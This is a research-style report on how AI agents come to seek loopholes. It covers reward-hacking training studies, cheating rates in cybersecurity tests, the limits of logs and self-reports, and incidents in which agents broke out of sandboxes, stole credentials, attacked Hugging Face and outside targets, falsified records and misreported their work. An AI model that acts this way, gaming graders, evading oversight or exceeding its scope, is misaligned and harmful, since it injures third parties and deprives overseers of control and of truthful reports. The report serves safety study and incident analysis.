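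OpenAI published a chart showing that the rate of out-of-bounds probing rose over part of one training run for the model behind most of the Hugging Face activity. Reinforcement would produce such a rise, but other factors could too. The model was becoming more capable and may have got better at exploring in general, and the share of broken tasks may have changed during training. OpenAI also knew by then what kind of behavior it was looking for. A second run with the broken tasks repaired would show how much those tasks contributed to the rise.

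In a later evaluation, the cybersecurity test that led to the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. This is also good evidence that failure prompts agents to search for loopholes, but it doesn't by itself show where they learned to respond this way.

### Training models on flawed tasks

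Controlled studies can deliberately put the flaws into training and compare the results. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, used four "vulnerability games", each with a different flaw:

- In the first, the style of a request was a clue to whether the model was being tested for safety. Models learned to behave safely only when it looked like a test.
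- In the second, models reported whether their own answers were correct, and the grader rarely checked. They learned to claim success regardless.
- In the third, the grader scored summaries by how many words they shared with a reference text. Models learned to copy text.
- In the fourth, the model's submission contained a score field that it could alter. Models learned to change the score.

Nobody told the models to cheat. In the first two games, they found the exploits by chance, were rewarded, and then used them more and more, according to *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, an account of the study from IBM Research, where much of the team works. In the summary game, copying was rewarded from the start, so the models had hardly anything to discover.

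The researchers then tested whether a model that had learned one exploit would use another without further training, or would learn it faster. Learning a second exploit faster is closer to a habit of searching for loopholes. IBM Research says that both generally happened and describes the exploits as general skills. The paper is more cautious, saying that they transfer "in structured but limited ways", and this claim is safer to rely on. All four flaws were also part of the task the model was given, so a model could learn to exploit them without learning to explore its surroundings.

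Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether teaching a model good principles first would keep it from learning to hack when later training rewarded hacking. They trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations, then trained both the original and the principled models on coding tasks that rewarded hacking. On one set of impossible tasks from ImpossibleBench, which the models hadn't trained on, the original model's hacking rate rose from 3 to 38 percent. The principled models learned to hack too, and continuing to reward them for following the constitution didn't reduce the hacking. The earlier training therefore gave little protection on tasks similar to those where hacking had been rewarded, but the principled models hacked less than the original model on simple writing tasks whose prompts described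 an exploitable grading method.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments. Anthropic's models had hacked some of these environments in earlier training runs, and reviewers had found that the others could be hacked. The researchers named the trained model Hacker-Opus and ran it through simulated cybersecurity tests based on recent incidents.

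In these simulations, Hacker-Opus broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials, and attacked its developer's and third parties' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the target seemed real and then attacked it. Before the hackable training, the same model never made an unauthorized attack.

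In these attacks, the agent took many steps toward something outside its folder, so they are much better evidence of opportunity-seeking than a higher cheating rate on faulty tests. In one simulation, however, the notes contained a ready-made idea.

The study has other limits. Another language model invented the responses to every command, so the simulations don't establish how often Hacker-Opus would have attacked or succeeded on real networks. Hacker-Opus was also trained on an unusually high concentration of flawed tasks. When Anthropic reviewed the environments in its normal training mix, it flagged over 10 percent of them for problems of all kinds, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

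The comparison with the earlier version of the model also has a weakness. That version had none of the extra training, so some of the change could have come from more training of any kind. Anthropic also ran the simulations on several of its public models, which have been through extensive training in screened environments, and none misbehaved to the same degree. That makes the flaws a more likely cause, though the public models differ from Hacker-Opus in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a much smaller study, used a cleaner control. It trained some models on 103 coding problems with wrong tests and others on the same problems with every loophole closed.

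### Caring about the score, or just carrying on

Researchers disagree about what such training produces. One hypothesis is that it selects for models that care about the score itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that getting a high score is a simple goal that works in every training task, so training may reinforce it more often than a trick that works in only a few. A model with this goal would treat honest work and hacking as two ways to get a high score.

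A competing explanation is that models learn a collection of habits, such as trying again, using whatever tool is available and making the result look finished. Training rewarded each habit, but they don't serve a single goal. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* leans toward this explanation. Based mostly on experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, it describes models that seek the appearance of success but attributes much of this to a "kludge of motivations". Both explanations trace the behavior to the same flawed incentives, and they predict much the same behavior when a loophole is easy to find.

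They differ more when no loophole is in sight.

| Situation | Model that cares about its score | Model with learned habits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work fails and a grader will score the result | Searches, even in unfamiliar settings | Searches mainly where the setting resembles training |
| Honest work fails and nothing suggests a grader | Unclear | Searches if the obstacle is a familiar one, such as a missing tool |
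| A believable promise of full marks for reporting failure | Reports the failure | May keep trying anyway |
| Honest work succeeds | Searches only if a shortcut promises a better score | Rarely searches, unless probing has become routine |

The second row is unclear because nobody knows how a model that pursues high scores behaves when it isn't being scored. Redwood Research thinks it might act as though it were still in training.

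Hacker-Opus fits the first column fairly well. Its reasoning focused strongly on satisfying the grader, and it appeared well behaved in tests that had no clear grader or offered no reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation or of seeking reward beyond the current task. But the absence of misbehavior is hard to interpret where misbehaving would have brought no reward.

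*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, measures how strongly graders' preferences influence a model's behavior without relying on what the model writes about graders. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain coding style and the developer prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the first copy uses the style in 90 percent of its programs and the second in 20 percent, the gap in the grader's favor is 70 percentage points. A model that ignored both the grader's and the developer's preferences would have a gap near zero, and one that followed the developer's would have a negative gap.

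For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap was 33 points before reward-hacking training and 86 points after it. The gap changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had also been trained to hack. It also grew over the training of OpenAI's o3, in checkpoints without safety training. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a late checkpoint broke an explicit promise in 87 percent of runs after learning that graders reward finishing the task by any means, but in only 9 percent after learning that they reward honesty. This is strong evidence that beliefs about grading can drive behavior. It isn't direct evidence of search, because the documents stated what the grader rewarded, so the models didn't have to look for a loophole.

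Højmark and colleagues also stress that a model can hack without any such interest. For example, it may have learned to mark difficult tests as skipped. Some of OpenAI's findings are consistent with this. In training, agents sometimes left notes on shared systems as a memory aid, and other agents found the notes and began using the same systems to communicate. OpenAI thinks the agents carried over a habit of working together from training with an official collaboration tool, where it was beneficial.

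The incidents of 2026 don't settle the matter either. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents in the Hugging Face case had worked out how to produce a valid answer code but kept working on ways to fool a further check that didn't exist. An agent that only had a habit of grabbing answers would probably have submitted the code, so the agents' beliefs about the grader mattered. In Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, the models pursued their assigned task recklessly but didn't try to hide what they had done. Anthropic found no single root cause for the models' biased reasoning about whether the targets were real. Such reasoning appeared in training but didn't become more common as training went on.

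Both descriptions may be true of the same model to different degrees. Researchers could distinguish them by breaking a familiar tool in an unscored task, and then offering full marks for an honest report in a scored one.

### Changing what training rewards

The most direct remedy is to repair impossible tasks, so that agents can succeed honestly instead of only through a loophole. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026 and reinstated flagged environments only after fixing them. Before that, its teams had been producing environments faster than anyone could check them. Even with the new process, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. OpenAI also tries to fix broken examples, but says that unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to guarantee that every task is solvable at scale.

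It can also be hard to tell which tasks are impossible, and some of the 198 unsolved cybersecurity tasks may only be very difficult. Repairing every task would remove the reward for searching for loopholes, but it wouldn't teach the agent what to do when a user gives it an impossible task.

Developers can also close the loopholes or stop rewarding out-of-scope success. *Maco-RL* deleted the version history and leftover copies that gave away answers, and restored the original tests before scoring. OpenAI plans to use additional reward models that score attempts for unsafe behavior as well as for results. If such a model had given no credit for the detour to the shared server, training would not have reinforced it. However, using a detector this way risks rewarding any misbehavior it misses. Deng and colleagues warn that models may learn to disguise their hacks, and Anthropic says it modified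 the monitor it uses in training to avoid encouraging evasion.

Rewarding honest reports of failure would change these calculations most. In the example with 16 attempts, giving the 15 reports full marks would make all the scores equal, so the detour would have no advantage. If the detour also scored zero, its advantage would be about −3.9. But the grader must be able to identify impossible tasks, or the agent will learn to give up on anything hard. Developers could address this by including some tasks that they have deliberately made impossible.

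OpenAI intends to train its models to be more honest about their failures, but models can game rewards for honesty. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, including excessive disclaimers that the model added to earn an honesty reward. To prevent this, a grader would have to check whether a report identifies the obstacle the model actually hit, not just whether it sounds candid. Even then, a model that mainly pursues a high score might report its failures accurately only as long as it predicts that doing so will be rewarded.

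## What logs, reasoning traces and self-reports reveal

An investigator who wants to know whether an agent exploited a loophole it came across or went looking for one often has only the record of a finished run. The log lists the commands the agent ran and their results, and the self-report is what the agent tells people afterwards. The log is usually the best place to start because the software around the agent records it, while the agent writes the reasoning trace and self-report.

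### Cheating in AISI's cybersecurity tests

In July 2026, AISI reported how often five models tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a simulated environment, by hacking within a defined scope. No prompt encouraged cheating. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope or did something the rules prohibited, even if the attempt failed.

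The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model. The rates come from AISI's charts, as reported in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

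With 475 runs, chance could move each rate by two or three percentage points, so the three OpenAI models are hard to tell apart. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, but in CheatBench the newer models used a larger share of the clues they found than the older ones did. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noted when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol that rates like these also depend on the wording of prompts and tasks.

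To find the cheating, AISI had a language model read the reasoning and actions of every run and label each attempt. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much it missed by testing it on cheating that people had already identified. AISI calls the rates lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases, but they are lower bounds only if the remaining false alarms are rarer than the misses. The monitor may also do worse on kinds of cheating that nobody has thought to look for.

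Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for leaks. Models sometimes tried more than one method in a single run. Because AISI included failed attempts, its rates capture more of the search for ways to cheat than most of CheatBench's rates do. But they count one web query the same as a long attack on the test's own servers.

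The clearest case of opportunity-seeking came from a test that was impossible to solve because AISI had misconfigured it. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an external internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert. Nothing leaked, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. A model that only used loopholes it came across would not have gone this far. But this was one run, and it doesn't show whether the same model would have stayed within scope if the test had been solvable.

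### What agents report afterwards

AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models didn't consistently acknowledge their cheating, and called it wrong less than half the time. Their answers also do little to show whether a model used an opportunity it came across or went looking for one, since a model can believe that a long search was allowed or that copying a visible file was wrong.

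The reports agents write without being questioned are also unreliable. Ozer and Nti examined 467 runs in which agents cheated on impossible coding tasks. In 55 percent of these runs, the agent disclosed the cheating at least partly in its final report. In 22 percent, the agent's report stated or implied that the code followed the specification when it didn't.

An honest report can still leave out most of an agent's search for opportunities. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with the logs of real developers' coding sessions. On average, a message mentioned about one in eleven of the agent's actions. Summaries have to be short, and the share was about the same whether or not the session later needed human correction, so the omissions aren't a sign of dishonesty. But a search consists largely of failed steps, which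 are easy to leave out of a summary. The reports also drifted toward the agent's original plan as its actions departed from that plan. An agent that planned to build a model of house prices but ended up attacking the grading server might therefore report mostly on the model.

### Why a trace is not proof of motive

Reasoning traces usually contain more detail than final reports, but they have gaps. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87 percent of its cheating cases. The amount this model reasons varies by action and can be zero, so a missing trace doesn't mean the model concealed anything. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorized action in 40 percent of cases.

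Agents that search for a way to cheat may reveal more in their traces than agents that take an opportunity they come across. According to a survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models often expose their intent when a hack requires several steps of reasoning and a lot of exploration, but often not when the hack is direct. Attacking a server, for example, takes more planning than copying a visible answer. If this holds generally, a trace with no mention of cheating is better evidence against a long search for a hack than against quick use of an open file. However, many traces from AISI's tests didn't mention the cheating, even though the hacking was complicated.

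Whether a model's reasoning trace mentions a piece of information also depends on how the model received it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions about topics such as a county vote on resettling refugees, along with a clue about the user's views. The clue had the same wording whether it appeared in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. When the answer took the user's side, the researchers checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the clue came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Warning the models that a monitor would review their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap.

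This matters because agents come across most loopholes through tools, such as when they list a folder or read a log. But a user's political views aren't a loophole, and some answers may have matched those views for other reasons, in which case there was no tailoring to record in the trace.

Even when a trace gives a reason for an agent's behavior, that reason may not be the cause. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on how to investigate worrying behavior, therefore uses traces as a source of hypotheses and tests those hypotheses by changing the agent's setting. In one case, described in an accompanying essay, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a file to a software project, but a check blocked the commit because of existing errors in the code. Kimi got around the check instead of fixing the errors in 13 percent of runs, and it often wrote in its traces that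 fixing them would be a lot of work. The workarounds became steadily rarer as the researchers reduced the number of errors, which is much better evidence of laziness than the remarks alone.

*Why did my model do that* points out that it is hard to know everything a change to the setting affects in these experiments. Deleting an answer file, for example, may also remove a hint that the task is a puzzle with a hidden trick.

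Examining a model's internal activity doesn't yet replace such experiments. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript. Most of the behaviors were simple, such as coding mistakes, so the tools might do better on an elaborate attempt to cheat, though that can't be assumed.

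### Coding a finished run

An investigator can learn a lot by recording the order of events before judging motives. AISI's monitor already labels individual actions. The scheme below also records what the agent had seen before each action and what it did next.

| What to record | Suggests taking | Suggests seeking | Needs a reading of motive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent had seen before each step | A usable loophole | No usable loophole | No |
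| First action outside the task | Opens or copies something it had seen | Scans, guesses or probes | No, if the scope is clear |
| Whether the task explains that action | Honest work led to the loophole | Honest work gives no reason for the probe | No, but it takes judgment about the task |
| Number of distinct routes tried | One | Several | No |
| What followed a block | Honest work or a report of the problem | Another forbidden route | No |
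| Whether the agent knew it was breaking a rule | Either answer is possible | Either answer is possible | Yes |

The most informative part of a log is the record of what the agent had seen before it first left the task. In the invented house-price runs at the start of this report, one agent saw the forgotten file and then copied it, while the other scanned the network before it had seen any loophole. The log shows this difference even if both reasoning traces are blank. It doesn't show whether an agent noticed a particular item on its screen, such as one file name in a listing of two thousand.

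Some actions are outside the task regardless of the reasoning in the trace. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, which nobody needs to do to solve a programming task honestly. Reading an error log is much harder to classify, so two people should label such cases independently to see how often they disagree.

The number of routes an agent tries depends on what counts as a distinct route. Trying fifty passwords on one login page is one route, while guessing a password and then exploiting a bug in the server is two. What the agent does after a failed attempt is especially revealing, but if its first loophole works, there is no failed attempt to observe.

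It can be hard to tell whether an agent knew it was breaking a rule. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores incidents partly on how far beyond its scope the agent "knowingly" went. This helps show how serious an incident was, but it requires judging what the agent believed. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), on agents that targeted real people online, couldn't establish when the agents understood that their actions were real.

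Leaving all the coding of long logs to another AI model is risky. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 of an agent's claims by hand and found that the log didn't support 63 of them. The AI judge had accepted 37 of those 63, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts. In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues found that AI analysts often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. A sensible precaution is to code the actions first, without the agent's reasoning, and have people check a sample.

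Logs can be wrong too. Wijk and colleagues found that many transcripts were missing small pieces, and that agents had experimented with making the record show a different command from the one they ran. Investigators should therefore compare the log with records from other systems where possible. Saving the state of the agent's files also helps, because without it nobody can rerun the task from where the agent stopped.

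### How much ten reruns can show

Suppose an investigator removes the loophole that an agent used and reruns the task ten times. The numbers here are invented. A non-searcher probes outside its task in 5 percent of runs, perhaps out of curiosity, and a searcher does so in 60 percent. The agent probes in three of the ten runs. The chance of exactly that result is

searcher: 120 × 0.6^3 × 0.4^7 ≈ 4.2%

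non-searcher: 120 × 0.05^3 × 0.95^7 ≈ 1.0%

The number 120 is the number of ways to choose three runs out of ten. The result is about four times as likely from a searcher as from a non-searcher. If the investigator considered both types equally likely beforehand, the probability that this agent is a searcher is now about 80 percent. If only one agent in ten is a searcher, the probability is about 31 percent.

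A single doubtful label can reverse the conclusion. If one of the three probes was really ordinary exploration, the count drops to two in ten runs, which favors the non-searcher by about 7 to 1. If the investigator missed a probe, the count rises to four in ten, which favors the searcher by more than 100 to 1. More runs strengthen the evidence considerably. Nine probes in 30 runs, the same share as three in ten, favor the searcher by about 67 to 1. This assumes the runs are independent, which they aren't if agents can read each other's notes.

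The calculation also assumes that every agent is one of the two types, but probing in three of ten runs doesn't fit either type well. A searcher should probe in about six runs and a non-searcher in one at most. An agent that probes in 30 percent of runs would probe in exactly three of ten about 27 percent of the time, so a 30 percent rate explains the result much better than either type does.

Such an agent might search mainly when honest work fails. If it searches in 60 percent of the runs where it gets stuck and 5 percent of the others, and it gets stuck in half of all runs, its overall rate is about 33 percent. More reruns with the same mix would confirm that rate but not explain it. To explain it, the investigator would have to compare reruns where honest work succeeds with reruns where it fails, as in the experiment proposed earlier.

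## Incidents in which agents left the bounds of their task

The best-documented case of AI agents leaving the bounds of their task is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI closed a route that its agents were using and then started thousands of new runs, which comes close to a rerun with the loophole removed. But the agents shared what they found, so the case is better evidence of how a group of agents behaves than of how any single agent does.

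### Blocked tasks in May

OpenAI trained and tested these agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. They could install software through an internal package server, which many agents shared. OpenAI traces the first signs of trouble to tasks that agents couldn't complete. On May 8, an agent was given a spreadsheet task that required Google Drive files it couldn't open. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent reasoned at length about other ways to finish, then tried to reach the internet through the package server. The attempt failed but left a stray file.

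On May 12, another agent couldn't get a protein database file it needed. It guessed that agents in other sandboxes might have the file and left them a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, an agent that did have internet access looked for the same file and ended up searching Hugging Face with an access token that a stranger had left exposed online.

Other agents probing the package server found notes like this and added their own, so the server gradually became a message board. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the server, partly by using information from the board.

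The agents with the spreadsheet and the missing protein file were opportunity-seeking, because they had no loophole at hand and began to look for one when they couldn't get something the task required. Asking other agents for a file is among the mildest forms of this behavior, though. The agents that found the notes are harder to classify, because they were already probing the server, but others had left the notes there.

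An OpenAI team noticed some of this early, around May 26, when it saw agents using the board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In each ExploitGym task, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

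### The repairs of July 5 and 6

By then, agents had also gained administrator rights on the package server, and late on July 4 their traffic crashed it. Over the next two days, OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the vulnerable paths it had identified and brought up a rebuilt server. The rebuild erased the message board. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed.

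Testing resumed on July 7, and just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again through a previously unknown flaw. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined had started at about 21:00 on July 7, so the repair may have held for only three hours after testing resumed. By 17:00 on July 8, agents were exchanging messages again by a different method, and at about 23:00 one of them set up what became the main board.

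Within a day after the old route to the internet was closed, agents found a new one and a new way to communicate. This is good evidence that their search didn't depend on the old route. If they had only been using a loophole they came across, closing it should have sent most of them back to their tasks or led them to report failure.

It is much weaker evidence about the typical agent. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of runs, and only one had to succeed. If there were 20,000 runs and each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a new route, the chance that at least one would find it is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^20,000, or about 98 percent. So a repair can be bypassed almost at once even if nearly every agent is unable to get around it.

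The new runs had no record of the old board, but OpenAI notes that it had trained the internal model behind most of them while the old board and internet route were available. The model may have learned in training that the package server was a good place to look. This also makes it hard to say whether the new route was displacement or replacement, since most of the new runs used an existing model.

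### Agents that opened routes and agents that joined

About 1,200 agents used the main board between July 8 and 13, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Wijk and colleagues. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Only a few agents took the main steps. One had concluded that its task was impossible and started the board by asking for ideas. It later asked whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. A second agent took up that request and, on July 10, found working credentials exposed online. Early the next morning, it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data. That afternoon, a third agent ran its own commands on the servers. Each did something no agent on the board had done before, but the second and third built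 on what others had posted.

Far more agents joined the attack after one confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. About 20 percent of the agents on the board were taking part at the time of the confirmation, and hundreds more then dropped other projects to join. Of the 533 agents active on the board during this period, over 90 percent joined quickly.

If "tens of thousands" of runs means at least 20,000, at most 6 percent of the agents used the board, but nearly all of those active on it during the attack took the opportunity it offered. This suggests that a few agents sought opportunities and hundreds of others took what those few had found. Similarly, in Vaid's small experiments with shared team records, most agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted.

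### Joiners that were already searching

Wijk and colleagues found that many agents, usually ones with an impossible task, had searched the package server for a way to cheat. There they noticed traces of other agents, which led them to the board. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". The agents that found the board were therefore mostly ones already looking for a way to cheat, so the 90 percent figure is weak evidence of what an agent with a solvable task would have done.

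The tasks that the agents discussed support this. By OpenAI's count, 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Failure is one possible reason, but agents also work longer on hard tasks and so have more time to find the board. OpenAI found that participation could rise with both the difficulty of the task and the amount of reasoning an agent did.

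It is also unclear how many tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, but models have produced correct answers for 78 percent of the tasks. Either the estimate is too high, or models got some of the correct answers without exploiting the specified flaw.

Many of the agents that joined were therefore looking for an opportunity and found one ready-made. The board gave them a route they might never have found alone, and it probably cut short any search they would have made. Nobody knows what they would have done without it. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied come almost entirely from agents that used the board, so they leave out agents that searched alone and failed, or that simply reported that the task was impossible.

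Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognized the activity as malicious and declined to join. Another kept using stolen credentials but wouldn't restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, put the idea to the board, and dropped it when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). Lemieux and Abouzeid quote another agent that wrote "We won't" and called the break-in "clearly unethical."

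Refusals like these seem to have been rare. At most 53 of the 533 agents failed to join quickly, and some of those may have run out of time rather than refused. Many that joined had written that the attack was outside their task. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it", which resembles excuses that human offenders give. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

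At about 01:30 on July 12, many of the attacking agents' runs stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. They responded to the lockout with less determination than the events of July 8 would suggest. One considered creating a new access token but decided to wait, and another took the lockout for a temporary fault. However, other agents running the same model went back to attacking the package server and regained administrator rights on it.

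### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Investigators agree on what the agents did but not on why. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, Hugging Face similarly concluded from its investigation that the agent seemed to have inferred that the company hosted reference solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, because the agents wrongly expected it to check how they had obtained the secret codes. Lu and Bengio (2026) adopt the same explanation in *AI Safety*, a short paper on lessons from the incidents.

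The accounts of the agents' motives overlap. An AI analyst tagged the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several. It tagged 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. When it had to choose one main motive, it chose the grader for about 60 percent of the agents and solutions or records for about 30 percent. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels closely, and they consider the two motives hard to separate in many cases.

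Other motives fit neither account. The analyst tagged 44 agents as exploring opportunistically, 25 as following an assignment from another agent or a division of labor, and 21 as helping their peers. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. An agent that takes part because another agent gave it a job affects Hugging Face in the same way, but it isn't clearly seeking an opportunity for itself.

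Whichever side of the dispute is right, the agents were searching for something outside their task, but how to prevent this depends on what they were looking for. If they were mainly looking for solutions, removing those from Hugging Face would have made it a less attractive target. If they were trying to satisfy a check that didn't exist, explaining plainly how the grader worked might have helped more.

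### Agents that targeted real people in AISI's tests

Between July 25 and 28, less than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of AISI's 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not need to break out of a sandbox, and none tried to. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 percent).

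In the most serious case, an agent searched the internet for terms related to its task and found a public software project. The agent seems to have wrongly believed that the project was connected to its target, according to excerpts from AISI's technical report in a blog post by Willison (2026), a software developer. The agent offered the project malicious code and invented people to vouch for it. When someone warned publicly that the code was harmful, the agent denied this, edited its earlier posts and considered starting again under a new identity. This was opportunity-seeking, since the agent created its own opportunity and changed its approach after the warning.

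A seemingly impossible task explains only part of this behavior. In a number of runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly believed there was no solution within the permitted scope. But the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. The task was still hard, so these agents, too, may have been failing to solve it by permitted means. The prompt also didn't specifically rule out using the open internet or manipulating people.

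Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cybersecurity filters attacked real targets. Those conditions made the attacks possible but don't fully explain them, because 112 of the 122 runs contained no such action.

The runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. As in the Hugging Face case, some agents opened a route and others later found it. The 21 percent rate for Mythos 5 may therefore overstate how often an isolated agent would have acted this way.

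A human maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's security team then noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and ended every run within an hour of the alert. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that general monitoring detected the transfers, and AISI says it had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran.

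### Anthropic's changing account

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) covers 141,006 test runs, six of which involved break-ins at three organizations. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open. The prompts also set no limits on where an agent could look for the secret it had to find.

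In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, found a real company with the same name, and broke into that company's systems. It continued after recognizing that the company was real.

In another run, Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious software package. This required an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. The model looked for a free number, tried several ways of getting money to buy one, and then found an email provider that didn't require one. Fifteen real systems installed the package. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.

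In the last of the six runs, an internal research model couldn't reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others, and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it determined that the company was real.

These runs are difficult to classify as taking or seeking an opportunity. The open connection was an opportunity the models happened to have, and they didn't need to defeat anything to use it. Scanning 9,000 targets and hunting at length for an email address took a lot of effort, but the task was to break into something, so the test called for heavy searching. A determined search can also go along with some restraint. The research model searched harder than most, and it was the only one of the three that stopped on its own, though only after it had broken in.

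In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On August 31, it still blamed its operations but also identified two faults in the models, which had reasoned toward a conclusion that let them continue and had been willing to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, the September assessment concluded that the models' reasoning about whether they were in a simulation was biased toward concluding that they were. In follow-up experiments, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. In a replication, it acted harmfully in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for newer models.

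The revision matters because the July account relied partly on what the models had written about their situation. A model that sincerely believes everything it can reach is part of an exercise isn't knowingly breaking a rule. But if it adopts that belief because the belief lets it continue, correcting one false statement in the prompt may not be enough, since it could find another excuse.

Anthropic also added a fourth break-in to its count of incidents. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried it out in January 2026. Anthropic's first review had missed the batch of transcripts that contained it, which the company came across in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and, according to SecurityWeek, found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

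### Probes of public data providers

All the incidents from July happened in tests of hacking ability, where an agent may simply extend an attack it was told to make. The research organization Transluce found similar behavior in tasks unrelated to hacking. Lemieux and Abouzeid summarize Transluce's analysis of records from urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses.

On three occasions between May 25 and June 21, agents with ordinary data-retrieval tasks probed public data providers for weaknesses when they couldn't get the data normally. One targeted a university's digital library. Another sent 12 probes to Data USA, a site for public statistics, after making a query in the wrong form. The third tried to download a dataset from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but the site's security service blocked it. Minutes later, the agent probed the site for a flaw, and it eventually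 got the same public file from a server the institute used for testing.

The known harm was small because none of the probes succeeded and the Australian file was public. But these cases are unusually clear evidence of opportunity-seeking misbehavior. An honest worker might retry a failed download or look for the file elsewhere, but wouldn't test a health agency's website for security flaws.

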